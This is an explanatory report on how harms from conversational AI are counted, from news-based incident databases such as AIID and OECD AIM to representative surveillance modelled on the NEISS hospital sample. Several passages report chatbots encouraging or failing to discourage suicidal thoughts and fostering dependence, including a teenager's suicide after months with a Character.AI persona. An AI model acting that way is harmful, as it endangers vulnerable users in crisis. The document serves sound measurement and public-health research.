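# Measuring how often conversational AI harms people: from news-based incident lists to representative surveillance

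## What harm surveillance measures and what AI incident lists record

Conversational AI is software that people talk to in ordinary language, including general assistants such as ChatGPT and companion chatbots that take on a persona, such as those of Character.AI. Since 2024, news stories and lawsuits have linked such systems to suicides, delusions and acts of violence. Most public knowledge of these harms comes from incident lists, which are open collections of reported AI harms that editors, volunteers and software compile mostly from news articles.

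An incident list can show that a harm happens, but not, for example, whether chatbots harmed more people per user this year than last year. That comparison requires a count of people harmed and a count of users, made the same way in both years. Public-health agencies call producing such numbers *surveillance*, meaning the continuous and systematic collection and analysis of data on harm in a population. Weekly counts of influenza cases from a fixed group of clinics are an example.

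*Exposure* is the amount of use during which harm could occur, counted in users, conversations or hours. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compiles figures showing that ChatGPT's exposure grew about sixfold in two years, from 140 million weekly users in January 2024 to some 850 million in December 2025. The *harm rate* is the number of harms divided by exposure. For example, if 200 people are harmed among 1 million users, the rate is 2 per 10,000. Aviation has long measured safety this way. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, a figure the AI Incident Database, one of the lists described below, cites as an example.

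Surveillance relies on partial data because nobody can observe every harm. The *inclusion probability* is the chance that a given harm, person or record enters the data. If 10 of 200 harms reach a list, the average inclusion probability is 5%. In a *probability sample*, every unit of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. For example, a company that draws 1,000 of its 1 million accounts by lottery gives each account a 1 in 1,000 chance. The *sampling frame* is the list of units from which the sample is drawn. Here it is the company's register of accounts, which omits people who use the chatbot without an account. In the simplest case, a unit's *weight* is one divided by its chance of selection, so each sampled account has a weight of 1,000 and represents 1,000 accounts. If 30 of the sampled users report that the chatbot made a crisis worse, the estimate for all account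 holders is 30 × 1,000, or 30,000.

An entry in an incident list also had some chance of being included, but that chance is unknown. The entries therefore can't be given sampling weights or used to estimate how common harm is in the population.

### One count, three causes

The number of entries that a list should contain, on average, is a product of three factors:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × inclusion probability

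Mengesha and colleagues set out these factors, as do Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. Both groups include Sean McGregor, who runs the AI Incident Database, so the warning comes partly from the keepers of the lists. With invented numbers, a count can double in several ways:

| Situation | Users | Harms per 10,000 users | People harmed | Inclusion probability | Recorded incidents |
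|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 1,000,000 | 2 | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Twice the users | 2,000,000 | 2 | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| Twice the harm rate | 1,000,000 | 4 | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| Twice the press coverage | 1,000,000 | 2 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Three times the users, safer product | 3,000,000 | 1.33 | 400 | 5% | 20 |

In the last row, the count doubled even though the risk to each user fell by a third. Counts this small also vary by chance. If the average is 10 entries a year, a year with 7 or 13 is not unusual.

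The growth of the count equals the growth of exposure times the growth of the harm rate times the growth of the inclusion probability. If the inclusion probability stays constant, an analyst who knows exposure can recover the trend in the harm rate without knowing what share of harms the list catches. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this argument when they prefer trends to absolute levels, but it holds only if the inclusion probability is in fact constant.

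Their own case study gives a rough check. It estimates how many conversations US users had with chatbots when seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. The team started from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They added estimates of user numbers and of the share of bad replies, and assumed that ChatGPT's figures hold for other chatbots. They arrived at about 4 million support-seeking conversations in 2024, 2.4 million of them with bad replies, and 12 million in 2025, 4 million of them with bad replies. Conversations tripled while bad replies grew 1.7-fold, so the share with bad replies fell from 60% to 33%.

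Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. That is less than one entry per million estimated bad conversations in 2024 and three per million in 2025. On these numbers, the inclusion probability more than tripled, while the harm rate fell by a smaller factor. The inputs are crude, and a bad reply does not necessarily cause an injury. The team's simulation assigns only a 59% probability to use having grown while the harm rate fell, and 32% to no classification. Still, anyone using the raw count to measure danger would have concluded that it rose sixfold.

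### How the four collections work

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) traces it to a spreadsheet in 2018. According to the AIID's *Initial Collection Methodology*, a research assistant compiled the first large batch by taking links that two earlier collectors had assembled, deriving search terms from them and reading the promising results on the first three pages of Google. Anyone can now submit a report, and the AIID's *About* page encourages people to do so when in doubt. In practice, a few people make most of the contributions. The same page credits one editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents and the next named contributor with 93.

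Editors then apply the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), which requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or a credible near miss, and adequate evidence. To judge causation, they ask whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI. They add further articles, later lawsuits and regulators' responses about the same incident to its existing record, so the database held 6,173 reports in May 2026 but far fewer incidents. The highest incident number was 1618 at the end of July.

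Two of the guide's rules matter for counting harms. Editors record public allegations without adjudicating them, and they normally leave out aggregate claims that nobody can break down into identifiable events. The second rule suits a catalogue of events, but it excludes the kind of finding that surveillance produces, such as the share of users who came to harm. It is also hard to apply consistently. Among the 12 matches for 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found six individual cases, three safety tests and three composite stories, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about its users. A single entry can represent one death or tens of thousands of conversations, and the team's software estimated that the 12 entries together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms.

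The AIID presents its contents as representative of "public incidents", not of all known incidents. Atherton (2026) warns in *AI Incident Roundup* that clusters among the 148 incidents added from May to July do not measure how often harms occurred. For instance, a group of entries from Kosovo resulted from his decision to search that country's press backwards in time. Incidents can also be added long after the harm occurred. Of the 11 chatbot entries in the same batch filed under self-harm, violence and interpersonal risks, at least eight concern events from 2024 or 2025.

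The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) almost entirely with software. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where harm could plausibly occur. The models then classify each article, and the event takes the most common label. To merge duplicates, the software finds the ten existing entries with summaries most similar to the new one, and a language model judges whether any of them belong together.

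The pipeline gathers articles for four days after an event, and the OECD acknowledges that later coverage is likely to be recorded as a separate event. This makes chatbot harm hard to count, because a death may reach the news when it happens, again when the family sues and again when the case settles. When Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for the self-harm question, they found 77 matching entries for 2025. Three cases remained after they removed duplicates and composite stories.

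Hazards also add to the total. In the copy that Mengesha and colleagues examined, 5,312 of 14,530 entries were hazards, more than a third. Recent ones on the OECD's *AIM* page include a UN official's call for regulation and a study that likens language models to a "cognitive virus". The total fell from about 17,629, when the newest entry was dated 14 September 2026, to about 17,048, when the newest was dated 16 September. The OECD is reclassifying its older entries with its current method, which may explain the drop.

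The OECD aptly describes AIM as a "media discourse monitor". It expects the entries to be only a subset of all incidents and does not vouch for their accuracy or completeness. When it launched AIM, it called media-reported incidents "only the tip of the iceberg". The one ratio AIM offers is incidents as a share of all AI news, which the OECD notes has fallen. More articles about AI companies' share prices would lower that ratio even if the amount of harm stayed the same. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, stays closer to what the data can support by sorting the entries into 14 themes and tracking each theme's share of coverage.

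AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) has a wider scope. It includes controversies as well as incidents, so an entry need not involve an injured person. It began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* catalogue entry, and grew into an independent public resource. Users can filter its spreadsheet by location, industry, technology and impact. According to an older description reproduced in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*, the repository had more than 1,000 entries, arranged by the year they were added, which may differ from the year of the event.

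The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label 1,600 AIID incidents by cause, type of risk and severity. It collects no incidents of its own, so its agreement with the AIID is not independent confirmation. The severity scale has five levels for each of 13 categories of harm, including psychological harm. It rates single incidents and misses harms that build up across many events, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* page acknowledges.

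Severity is hard to rate, even for people. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot on ten incidents in which two expert reviewers reached an agreement score of 0.31, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Several models matched the reviewers' agreed ratings at least that well, but the reviewers' own agreement was low. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* page introduces the tracker by stating that AI incidents are on the rise. The tracker's data can't firmly support that claim because, as the page later cautions, voluntary reporting biases the sample and trends are only indicative.

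### Noticing a harm and estimating how common it is

A monitoring system has to detect kinds of harm that nobody has described before and estimate how common the known kinds are. Data that serve one purpose well can be nearly useless for the other.

In the earlier example, 200 of 1 million users come to harm. If each harm has an independent 5% chance of reaching a list, the chance that at least one is listed is above 99.99% (1 − 0.95²⁰⁰). A random sample of 1,000 users has only an 18% chance of including any of the 200 (1 − 0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰). A list is therefore much more likely to reveal a rare harm, even though its cases are collected haphazardly. One well-documented case may be enough to start an investigation, and it is often enough for the AIID's stated purpose of helping developers avoid repeating past failures.

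A representative sample, however, is better than an incident list for estimating the total number of harms. Ten entries on a list could reflect 200 harms if each had a 5% chance of being listed, but they could equally reflect 20 harms at 50% or 10,000 at 0.1%. If the sampled users all respond and answer accurately, the sample in which 30 of 1,000 reported a worsened crisis gives an estimate of 30,000, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19,000 to 41,000. That range is wide, but the analyst can calculate it and can narrow it by sampling more people.

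An empty list is weak evidence of safety for the same reason. If each harm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming public, there is an 82% chance that none of 200 harms will. Abraham and colleagues call the first phase of an AI harm "No Evidenced Occurrence" and warn against taking it as proof that no harm has occurred.

Mengesha and colleagues treat recorded incidents as a hard lower bound on the true number. That is too strong for lists that contain unadjudicated allegations and duplicates, though a list could provide a lower bound if someone had checked its entries and merged the duplicates by hand.

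Statistical corrections to incident counts also have limits. Abraham and colleagues adjusted AIID counts for reporting delay, exposure and media attention, but concluded that such models cannot determine risk on their own and proposed that expert panels interpret the results. Their evidence was strongest for self-driving cars, because California requires companies testing them to report collisions and has records of the miles driven. Mengesha and colleagues judge self-harm involving chatbots too private for incident reports to capture, and suggest using prevalence surveys and company data instead.

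## How news-based incident lists select their cases

Suppose a man tells a chatbot about his suicidal thoughts over several weeks, the chatbot encourages them, and he ends up in hospital. For his case to enter an incident list, someone must first notice that he came to harm. The chat history must still exist, and someone, perhaps his sister, must read it and connect the crisis to the chatbot. The family must then tell a journalist, a lawyer or the list itself. If they go to a journalist, an editor must consider the story worth publishing, and a contributor or a program must find the article. The case must also meet the list's definition of an incident.

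Mengesha and colleagues describe the path from harm to database entry as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution to AI, recording, disclosure and reporting, capture by the database, and fit with its scope. Several biases act on more than one filter, including how much the story appeals to the media, the victim's language and location, and the incentives to disclose. A shocking chatbot reply that spreads on social media and draws a company statement is likely to be included. Harms that emerge through lawsuits or academic surveys have a moderate chance of inclusion, and slow, diffuse harm to people whom journalists seldom cover has a low chance.

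### How the filters compound

Each filter passes only a share of the cases that reach it, so a case's probability of being listed is the product of the six shares. The shares below are invented.

| Filter | Teenager's death, chat history saved | Adult's growing dependence over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the harm | 95% | 30% |
| Someone links it to the chatbot | 40% | 20% |
| A record survives | 80% | 50% |
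| The story reaches the press | 30% | 2% |
| The list picks up the story | 80% | 30% |
| The case fits the list's scope | 95% | 50% |
| **Inclusion probability** | **6.9%** | **0.009%** |

Each filter in the first column removes at most 70% of the cases, but together they remove 93%. If there were 100 such deaths and 100,000 cases of dependence, the list would contain about seven deaths and nine cases of dependence. A reader might conclude that the two harms were about equally common, even though dependence was a thousand times as common.

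Small changes also compound. If each of the six shares in the first column rose by 5% of its value (from 40% to 42%, for example), the inclusion probability would rise by 34% (1.05⁶ = 1.34).

The number of entries on the list also depends on the mix of harms. If deaths doubled to 200 and dependence stayed the same, the list would grow by more than 40%, from about 16 entries to 23, but the number of people harmed would rise by only 0.1%. Analysts therefore have to calculate trends separately for each kind of harm.

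After a case passes the list's filters, editors may split it into several entries or merge it with other cases, so a single case can account for more or less than one entry.

### Self-harm cases in two lists

Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID and AIM for conversations that matched their self-harm question. For the AIID, they used a language model to check whether each incident matched and to estimate the lowest and highest number of harms it represented. AIM has no bulk download, so they filtered the results on its website, downloaded them in batches of up to 100 and combined them.

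| What the team counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AIID: matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| AIID: entries about individual cases | 2 | 6 |
| AIID: harms, as estimated by the software | 2 | 10,014–110,025 |
| AIM: matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| AIM: individual cases, without duplicates or composite stories | 1 | 3 |

The problem grew threefold, sixfold, almost tenfold or at least 5,000-fold, depending on the row. The last figure comes almost entirely from two composite entries, which raised the harm count by four to five orders of magnitude. One drew on OpenAI's statement about its users, and the other on an assessment, covering several platforms, of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harms such as suicide. Neither entry is a count of people harmed by a chatbot. OpenAI's figure covers users who brought up suicide, so it is closer to a measure of exposure.

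The software's matching was probably not the main weakness. In a small check on chatbot incidents, the software's average agreement with human raters was 0.81, compared with 0.68 between the raters. The team suspects that some labels leaked during the rating, which would inflate the 0.81. Both scores cover only the matching, not the estimates of how many harms each entry represented.

The individual cases are a better basis for comparison, but there are very few of them. If the expected number of cases had been the same in both years, the AIID's eight cases would still have split at least this unevenly towards 2025 about 14% of the time, and AIM's four cases 31% of the time. Under the team's own procedure, the analyst should abstain when either period has fewer than three full matches, and the AIID had two for 2024. The team used the lists mainly for context and based its trend on other data.

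### What the lists miss

In the largest study of what these lists contain about children, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving people under 18. Of these, 1,143 came from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. Only some of the incidents involve chatbots. Others involve apps that generate nude images of classmates and a school weapons detector that mistook a bag of chips for a gun.

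Sexualisation was the most common specific harm to an individual child, with 316 incidents, and another 131 involved sexual exploitation. Psychological harms accounted for 409 incidents, including 79 of compulsive use and 69 of self-harm. No incident fell into the codebook's category for desensitisation. The researchers warn against reading this ranking as a measure of how common the harms are. They write that dependency, subtle persuasion and lasting difficulty in regulating emotions "accumulate privately and rarely generate a discrete reportable event".

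One of their worked examples shows how a slow harm can enter a list because of its outcome. A 14-year-old formed a relationship with a Character.AI persona over several months and died by suicide. The researchers recorded the harm as loss of life and included the months of dependence only in their code for what went wrong with the product. A child who became just as dependent and later recovered would probably not be in the data.

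The data also contain no accounts from children themselves. Every incident reached the lists through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform. These sources can document a death or a lawsuit, but they may never learn that a child stopped sleeping or felt unable to stop talking to a chatbot. For 112 incidents, the reports gave too little detail for the researchers to assign any category of individual harm.

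The sources were also mostly in English, and Jiao and colleagues did not record the country of each incident, so they could not measure how unevenly the sources covered different countries. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to investors, warns that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. In its data, OpenAI has more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. That could reflect OpenAI's products, its number of users or the attention it gets from journalists. Incident counts are therefore as unreliable for comparing companies as they are for comparing years.

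### A test against mandatory collision reports

To measure how well a list tracks harm, a researcher needs a second record that does not depend on the news. No such record exists for chatbots, but California's mandatory collision reports provide one for self-driving cars. Companies must file them with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days of a collision and report their autonomous miles each year, or face penalties.

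Abraham and colleagues compared this record with the AIID. They started with 75 self-driving incidents in the AIID, from July 2014 to February 2025, and 793 collision reports from the state. The comparison covers January 2019 to February 2025, which the paper gives as 85 months, although those dates span 74. The AIID listed zero to four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month.

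The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. News coverage can lag behind events, so the team also shifted the series against each other by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, with the AIID two months behind, and none of the correlations from these shifts was statistically significant.

Even an unbiased list of this size would have tracked the collisions only loosely. Suppose that California had an average of 10 collisions a month with a standard deviation of 5, and that the list caught each collision with a constant probability *p* of 8%. The expected correlation would be:

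1 / √(1 + (1 − *p*) × mean / (*p* × variance)) = 1 / √(1 + 0.92 × 10 / (0.08 × 25)) ≈ 0.42

The expected correlation of 0.42 is well below 1 because the list catches only a few collisions each month, by chance. With 74 months of data, the 95% confidence interval around the observed correlation of 0.123 runs from about −0.11 to 0.34, which excludes 0.42. But if the standard deviation were 3, the expected correlation would be 0.27, which is inside the interval. The low correlation shows that the AIID is a poor guide to individual months, but it does not prove that the inclusion probability changed.

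The team then applied its six-phase scheme, which labels each month by the level and recent direction of the count. The phases range from "No Evidenced Occurrence" through "Rapid Expansion" to "Rare and Mitigated". The two series received the same label in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was (15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7) = 0.062, which is close to zero.

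The scheme made some of this disagreement unavoidable because it automatically labels a month with no incidents "No Evidenced Occurrence". The AIID had 46 such months and California had none, so agreement could not have exceeded 46%. But the empty months also show that someone relying on the AIID would have seen no incidents in more than half of the months compared, even though cars were colliding in those months.

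An algorithm that detects shifts in a series' average level found five in the state's data, in April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023 and November 2024. It found three in the AIID, and only those in February 2021 and November 2024 matched shifts in the state's data. The team suggests that the shifts missing from the AIID reflect changes in testing during the pandemic and the suspension of Cruise, a robotaxi company.

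The two records diverge most clearly in the case of Cruise, which paused its operations after one of its cars struck a pedestrian in October 2023 and dragged them along the road. Cruise's reported collisions, which had been running at six to eight a month, fell to almost none. In the AIID, the average level of self-driving incidents was 0.37 standard deviations higher in the six months after the pause than in the six months before. The team attributes this increase to a surge in coverage. Although the increase was not statistically significant, the AIID did not reflect the fall in collisions.

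The team used the mileage reports to test whether the risk per mile had changed. From December 2020 to November 2024, companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles and the AIID recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly number of incidents was roughly flat, while the number per million miles fell by 0.023 a month. If there were no real trend, a slope at least that steep would still appear about 27% of the time, so the data do not establish that the cars became safer. Still, a flat count is compatible with a falling rate, and checking for one requires mileage data.

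The two records also differ in scope, which probably lowered their agreement. The AIID's incidents come from several jurisdictions and are not all collisions. They include allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software and a case of a navigation app directing drivers towards wildfires.

The test shows that the AIID can miss large changes in a harm, but it does not show how large the AIID's errors are likely to be for chatbots. They may be larger, because a collision has a time, a place and a vehicle with a known operator, whereas a crisis that follows a private conversation may have no witness. But California's record includes minor collisions that newspapers have little reason to cover, so a list might track deaths linked to chatbots better than the AIID tracked minor crashes. The comparison was also monthly, and a list that fails month by month could still reveal a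 large change over several years.

The text of the reports was more useful than the counts. Abraham and colleagues read the AIID's self-driving incidents and identified Waymo's arrival in California, Cruise's expansion and Cruise's withdrawal as turning points. Two of these matched important shifts in the state's data. But the team already had those data, so this was not a blind test.

### What protest researchers learned from newspapers

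Sociologists faced the same problem when they used newspapers to count protests. Many assumed that newspapers covered a constant share of protests, or at least selected them in a consistent way. Researchers could later check these assumptions against police logs and permits.

Oliver and Myers (1999), in *How Events Enter the Public Sphere*, searched local newspapers for 382 public events from one year of police records in a small US city. The papers had covered 32% of them, and were more likely to cover events that were large, involved conflict, had business sponsors or took place in central locations. National newspapers miss many events that local ones report. Maney and Oliver, in *Finding Collective Events*, cite a 1977 finding that the *New York Times* covered 18.3% of the protests that local newspapers reported in 43 US cities.

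Coverage also depended on what else was in the news. *Images of protest* (McCarthy, McPhail and Smith, 1996) compared police records of demonstrations in Washington in 1982 and 1991 with coverage in two newspapers and on three television networks. The strongest predictors of coverage were a demonstration's size and existing media interest in its subject. *Political Processes and Local Newspaper Coverage of Protest Events* (Oliver and Maney, 2000) found that protests in another US city received less coverage while the legislature was in session.

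These shifts can make a rising trend look like a falling one. In *News as Data, News as Action*, Oliver (2014) reports that newspapers in Madison, Wisconsin, covered fewer protests in 1996 even though police records showed more. She speculates that election news crowded out protest coverage. She also notes that the share of Washington demonstrations that received coverage fell sharply between 1982 and 1991, even among the largest.

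Oliver also observed that Madison's newspapers missed many protests but covered the large ones, so the events they reported included most of the people who took part. An AI incident list might similarly include a high share of the most serious cases and hardly any of the milder ones. The police records also had large gaps. Of the May 1994 public events that researchers found in either source, 63% appeared only in newspapers, 15% only in police records and 22% in both. An incomplete official record can therefore still reveal some of the cases a list has missed.

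### When a biased list can still be useful

Even a heavily biased list can reveal new kinds of harm. In the child-incident study, Jiao and colleagues began with harm categories designed mainly for adults and found child cases that did not fit, so they added types such as compulsive use and over-reliance.

A hand-checked list can also provide a minimum number of people harmed, but it may be very low. AIM's three individual cases from 2025 involved four people harmed, which helps little when Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots gave millions of bad replies. The team acknowledges that, at current reporting levels, the minimum usually has little effect on its classifications. The software's figure of 10,014 is not a valid minimum because it depends on composite stories that are not counts of harmed people.

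The most ambitious defence of these lists, that they can reveal trends, holds only if the inclusion probability stays constant. Even a small change can produce a false trend. Suppose a list grows from 10 cases to 20 while the number of users grows by half. The harm rate appears to have risen by a third. But if the inclusion probability rose from 5% to 6.7% over the same period, the harm rate did not change. In the six-filter example, a 5% relative increase in the share of cases passing each filter would be enough to cause that rise.

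A list's editors can keep their search methods and definitions constant, but those affect only the last two filters. The editors cannot control whether a family checks a relative's phone after a death or contacts a journalist about what they find. Publicity about one lawsuit could make other families more likely to do both.

The best evidence that newspapers' selection patterns stay stable over time comes from Minsk as communism ended. *Assessing stability in the patterns of selection bias in newspaper coverage* (McCarthy, Titarenko and colleagues, 2008) compared police records of 817 protests between 1990 and 1995 with coverage in the city's four daily newspapers. Throughout that period, the papers were more likely to cover large protests and those with strong sponsors.

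Even if newspapers' preferences stay the same, the share of events they cover can change. If they cover 50% of large protests and 10% of small ones in one year, then 25% and 5% the next, a large protest is still five times as likely to be covered as a small one. But the number of reported protests would halve, even if the actual numbers of large and small protests stayed the same.

Abraham and colleagues tested the effect of media attention directly, using 296 deepfake incidents from the AIID between 2017 and 2025. They measured attention by Google searches for "deepfake" and adjusted for time and the availability of deepfake tools. When searches were one standard deviation higher, the expected number of incidents was 1.88 times as high. The 95% confidence interval implied by their standard error runs from about 0.85 to 4.2, so the data are compatible with no effect or with a fourfold increase.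 The direction of causation is also unclear, because a notorious deepfake can prompt searches for the term.

The same data suggest that incidents now enter the AIID sooner after they happen. Some deepfake incidents from before 2019 were added years later, whereas the median delay for incidents after 2021 was one day. Part of this difference is an artefact, because recent incidents that will take years to surface are not yet in the data. But if the delay really has shortened, comparisons between early and recent years are unreliable unless the analyst corrects for the delay.

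It is also uncertain whether incidents are becoming more or less likely to be listed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, notes that growing public attention increases reporting to the AIID, while individual incidents may receive less coverage as AI becomes routine. It suggests that the resulting under-reporting is probably the much stronger effect.

The self-harm figures suggest the opposite, at least between 2024 and 2025. Even without the composite stories and safety tests, the AIID's implied inclusion probability rose about 1.8-fold, because the number of individual cases grew faster than the estimated number of bad replies. This estimate is rough because it relies on eight cases. But if a change of that size is plausible, an analyst would need to see listed cases per conversation almost double before concluding that chatbots had become more dangerous.

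## How product-injury surveillance moved from anecdote to a hospital sample

US officials faced much the same problem with household products in the 1960s. They learned about dangerous products mainly from complaints, newspaper stories and lawsuits, so they knew only of cases someone had chosen to report. In 1967, President Lyndon Johnson and Congress created the National Commission on Product Safety to study how well existing measures protected people from hazardous household products, as the law review article *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1975) recounts. The commission held 22 days of hearings between 1968 and 1970. According to *Governing Safety*, a history of the commission, many of the hearings dealt with efforts by companies and non-profits to keep products safe without federal intervention.

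According to the commission's final report, which Senator Moss cited at a U.S. Senate hearing, incidents connected with consumer products injured 20 million people each year, permanently disabled 110,000 and killed 30,000. The commission recommended an independent safety agency, and Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC).

A regulator can't tell from a national total which products to deal with first. It can't tell from complaints either, because people are more likely to report a television that catches fire than a fall on the stairs.

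A sample of hospitals produced a different kind of ranking, which included injuries few people would write to a newspaper about, such as those involving tables. The National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS) collects records from a sample of US emergency departments. CPSC used a year of its data from mid-1973 to rank the products that injured women and children most often and most severely. Bicycles came first for children under 16, non-glass tables for children under five, and stairs, ramps and landings for women.

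### From 119 hospitals to about 70

*The NEISS Sample (Design and Implementation) From 1979 to 1996* (Schroeder and Ault, 2001) traces NEISS to the last two months of 1970, when its designers drew up a sample of 119 hospitals to represent all general hospitals with emergency departments in the 48 contiguous states. The Food and Drug Administration began recruiting the hospitals in May 1971, and CPSC took over the system when the agency started work in 1973.

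The sample has since shrunk and grown with CPSC's budget:

| Year | Hospitals in the sample | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 119 | First sample |
| 1979 | 74 | Redesign planned for 130, never fully funded |
| 1984 | 64 | Budget cuts |
| 1989 | 62 | Hospital closures |
| 1991 | 91 | Twice as many hospitals in the three larger size groups |
| 1997 | 101 | New sample, with a separate group for children's hospitals |
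| 2025 | 77 reporting, of 100 planned | New sample, drawn in 2021 |

The 1978 redesign divided its 130 hospitals into two halves, to be recruited in turn. CPSC could afford only the first half, so it added a few of the largest hospitals and burn centres to provide enough cases for follow-up interviews. The 1991 expansion served a similar purpose. It raised the number of injury reports to about 290,000 a year and let investigators find enough cases of a particular kind sooner.

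In 1995, CPSC also added nine children's hospitals to the system but gave their cases a weight of zero. Investigators could use these hospitals to find injured children quickly and notice hazards without distorting the national estimates of how common those hazards were, which still came only from the probability sample.

In 2000, CPSC and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) made the largest expansion of NEISS, extending it to all injuries treated in emergency departments. This All Injury Program covered assaults, suicide attempts and injuries that involved no product, such as a fall on the ground.

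In 2025, CPSC's *Supporting Statement for Collection of Information* put the cost of the whole system at $9.4 million a year. Hospitals and contractors received $6.9 million, and the rest paid for CPSC staff. The agency expected coders to review 4.5 million emergency records that year and report 1.15 million cases, at about $8 per case. About 450,000 of the cases would involve consumer products, and the All Injury Program would supply the other 700,000, including 38,000 cases of self-inflicted violence.

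The programme ended in 2025. The CDC's injury centre lost about 200 staff that April, according to Axios' *Accidental death data threatened by Trump CDC cuts* (2025). Carrier Management (2025) reported that an email of 11 April told hospitals the programme was ending. The CDC had not restarted it by July 2026, according to KFF Health News' *Trump Administration Demands Hospitals Share Emergency Room Records* (2026). NEISS therefore stopped recording adult suicide attempts, its closest measure of the harms that chatbots may contribute to, just as public concern about those harms was growing.

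The remaining product-injury system, NEISS, is also weak. It has roughly 70 participating hospitals, and 14 states have none (CPSC, 2026). CPSC plans to replace it by early 2027 with NEISS-R, which would draw on electronic health records from 100 hospitals across all 50 states. A contractor, Konza Health, would filter the records before CPSC received them. The number of records would grow from about 400,000 to about 2 million a year, according to Foley & Lardner's *CPSC Announces Updated National Electronic Injury Surveillance System*.

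Hospitals have a reason to want automation, because manual coding takes so much labour that it has discouraged some from joining, according to the American Hospital Association (2026). But the new system would first send patients' names, addresses and diagnoses to the contractor, and Konza told hospitals that they had to take part. Several large hospital groups declined or held back. In August 2026, CPSC's acting chairman said that participation would remain voluntary, as Route Fifty's *Trump administration softens demand for hospitals to share emergency room medical records* (2026) reports. The following month, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter urging CPSC to suspend the project on the grounds that the agency had skipped the public consultation that federal law requires.

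The dispute affects the statistics as well as patients' privacy, because each refusal makes the sample less like the one the statisticians drew. CPSC also plans to work only with hospitals connected to a federal network for sharing health data. Unless every hospital joins that network, the sample will no longer represent all emergency departments, however many records it contains.

### From a list of hospitals to a national estimate

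CPSC used a list of US hospitals that it bought from the American Hospital Association as its sampling frame, according to the agency's *Supporting Statement for Collection of Information*. The 2020 edition, from which CPSC drew the current sample, contained 4,723 eligible emergency departments with about 156 million visits a year.

The next step is to divide the list into strata, which are groups of similar hospitals. NEISS has four strata based on the number of emergency visits and a fifth for children's hospitals. A purely random draw of 100 hospitals might include very few of the busiest ones, which treat far more injuries than the others. Drawing a fixed number from each stratum prevents that.

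| Stratum | Emergency visits a year | Hospitals on the list | Selected | Basic weight | Reporting in 2024 | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | up to 33,280 | 2,984 | 43 | 69.4 | 31 | 96.3 |
| Medium | 33,281–56,995 | 860 | 26 | 33.1 | 18 | 47.8 |
| Large | 56,996–92,195 | 528 | 12 | 44.0 | 10 | 52.8 |
| Very large | 92,196 or more | 286 | 11 | 26.0 | 10 | 28.6 |
| Children's | any | 65 | 8 | 8.1 | 8 | 8.1 |

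The basic weight is the number of hospitals on the list divided by the number selected. The adjusted weight also accounts for selected hospitals that don't report, assuming they all still have emergency departments.

Within each stratum, the statisticians list the hospitals by location and randomly select some spread along the list, which helps to represent different parts of the country.

Some selected hospitals refuse to take part. In the older samples, statisticians chose alternates in advance. Recruiters approached the first alternate only after repeatedly failing to persuade the original hospital, and the second only if the first refused. If an alternate later dropped out, they tried the original hospital again. An alternate had the same chance of selection as the hospital it replaced, so it received the same weight. CPSC now recruits the nearest hospital in the same stratum instead.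 Replacing hospitals by either method keeps up their number, but it doesn't remove the bias that arises if the hospitals that refuse treat different kinds of injury from those that accept.

CPSC's *NEISS Frequently Asked Questions* describes the daily work at a participating hospital. When an injured patient arrives, a staff member asks how the injury happened and writes the answer in the medical record. At the end of the day, a coordinator reads all the emergency records and selects those that meet the written criteria. For each one, the coordinator enters the patient's age, the diagnosis, the injured body part, where the injury happened and a code for each product involved, and writes a short account of the event. The product codes distinguish walk-behind lawn mowers from riding mowers. Software rejects impossible entries, such as a concussion of the foot.

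Half of the records from 2023 reached CPSC within seven days of treatment, and 90% within 52 days. Analysts start screening them for new hazards on the day they arrive. They can also search the brief accounts in the records for details that have no code. CPSC's *National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS)* page gives the example of searching bicycle cases for "eating" to find people hurt while eating on a bicycle.

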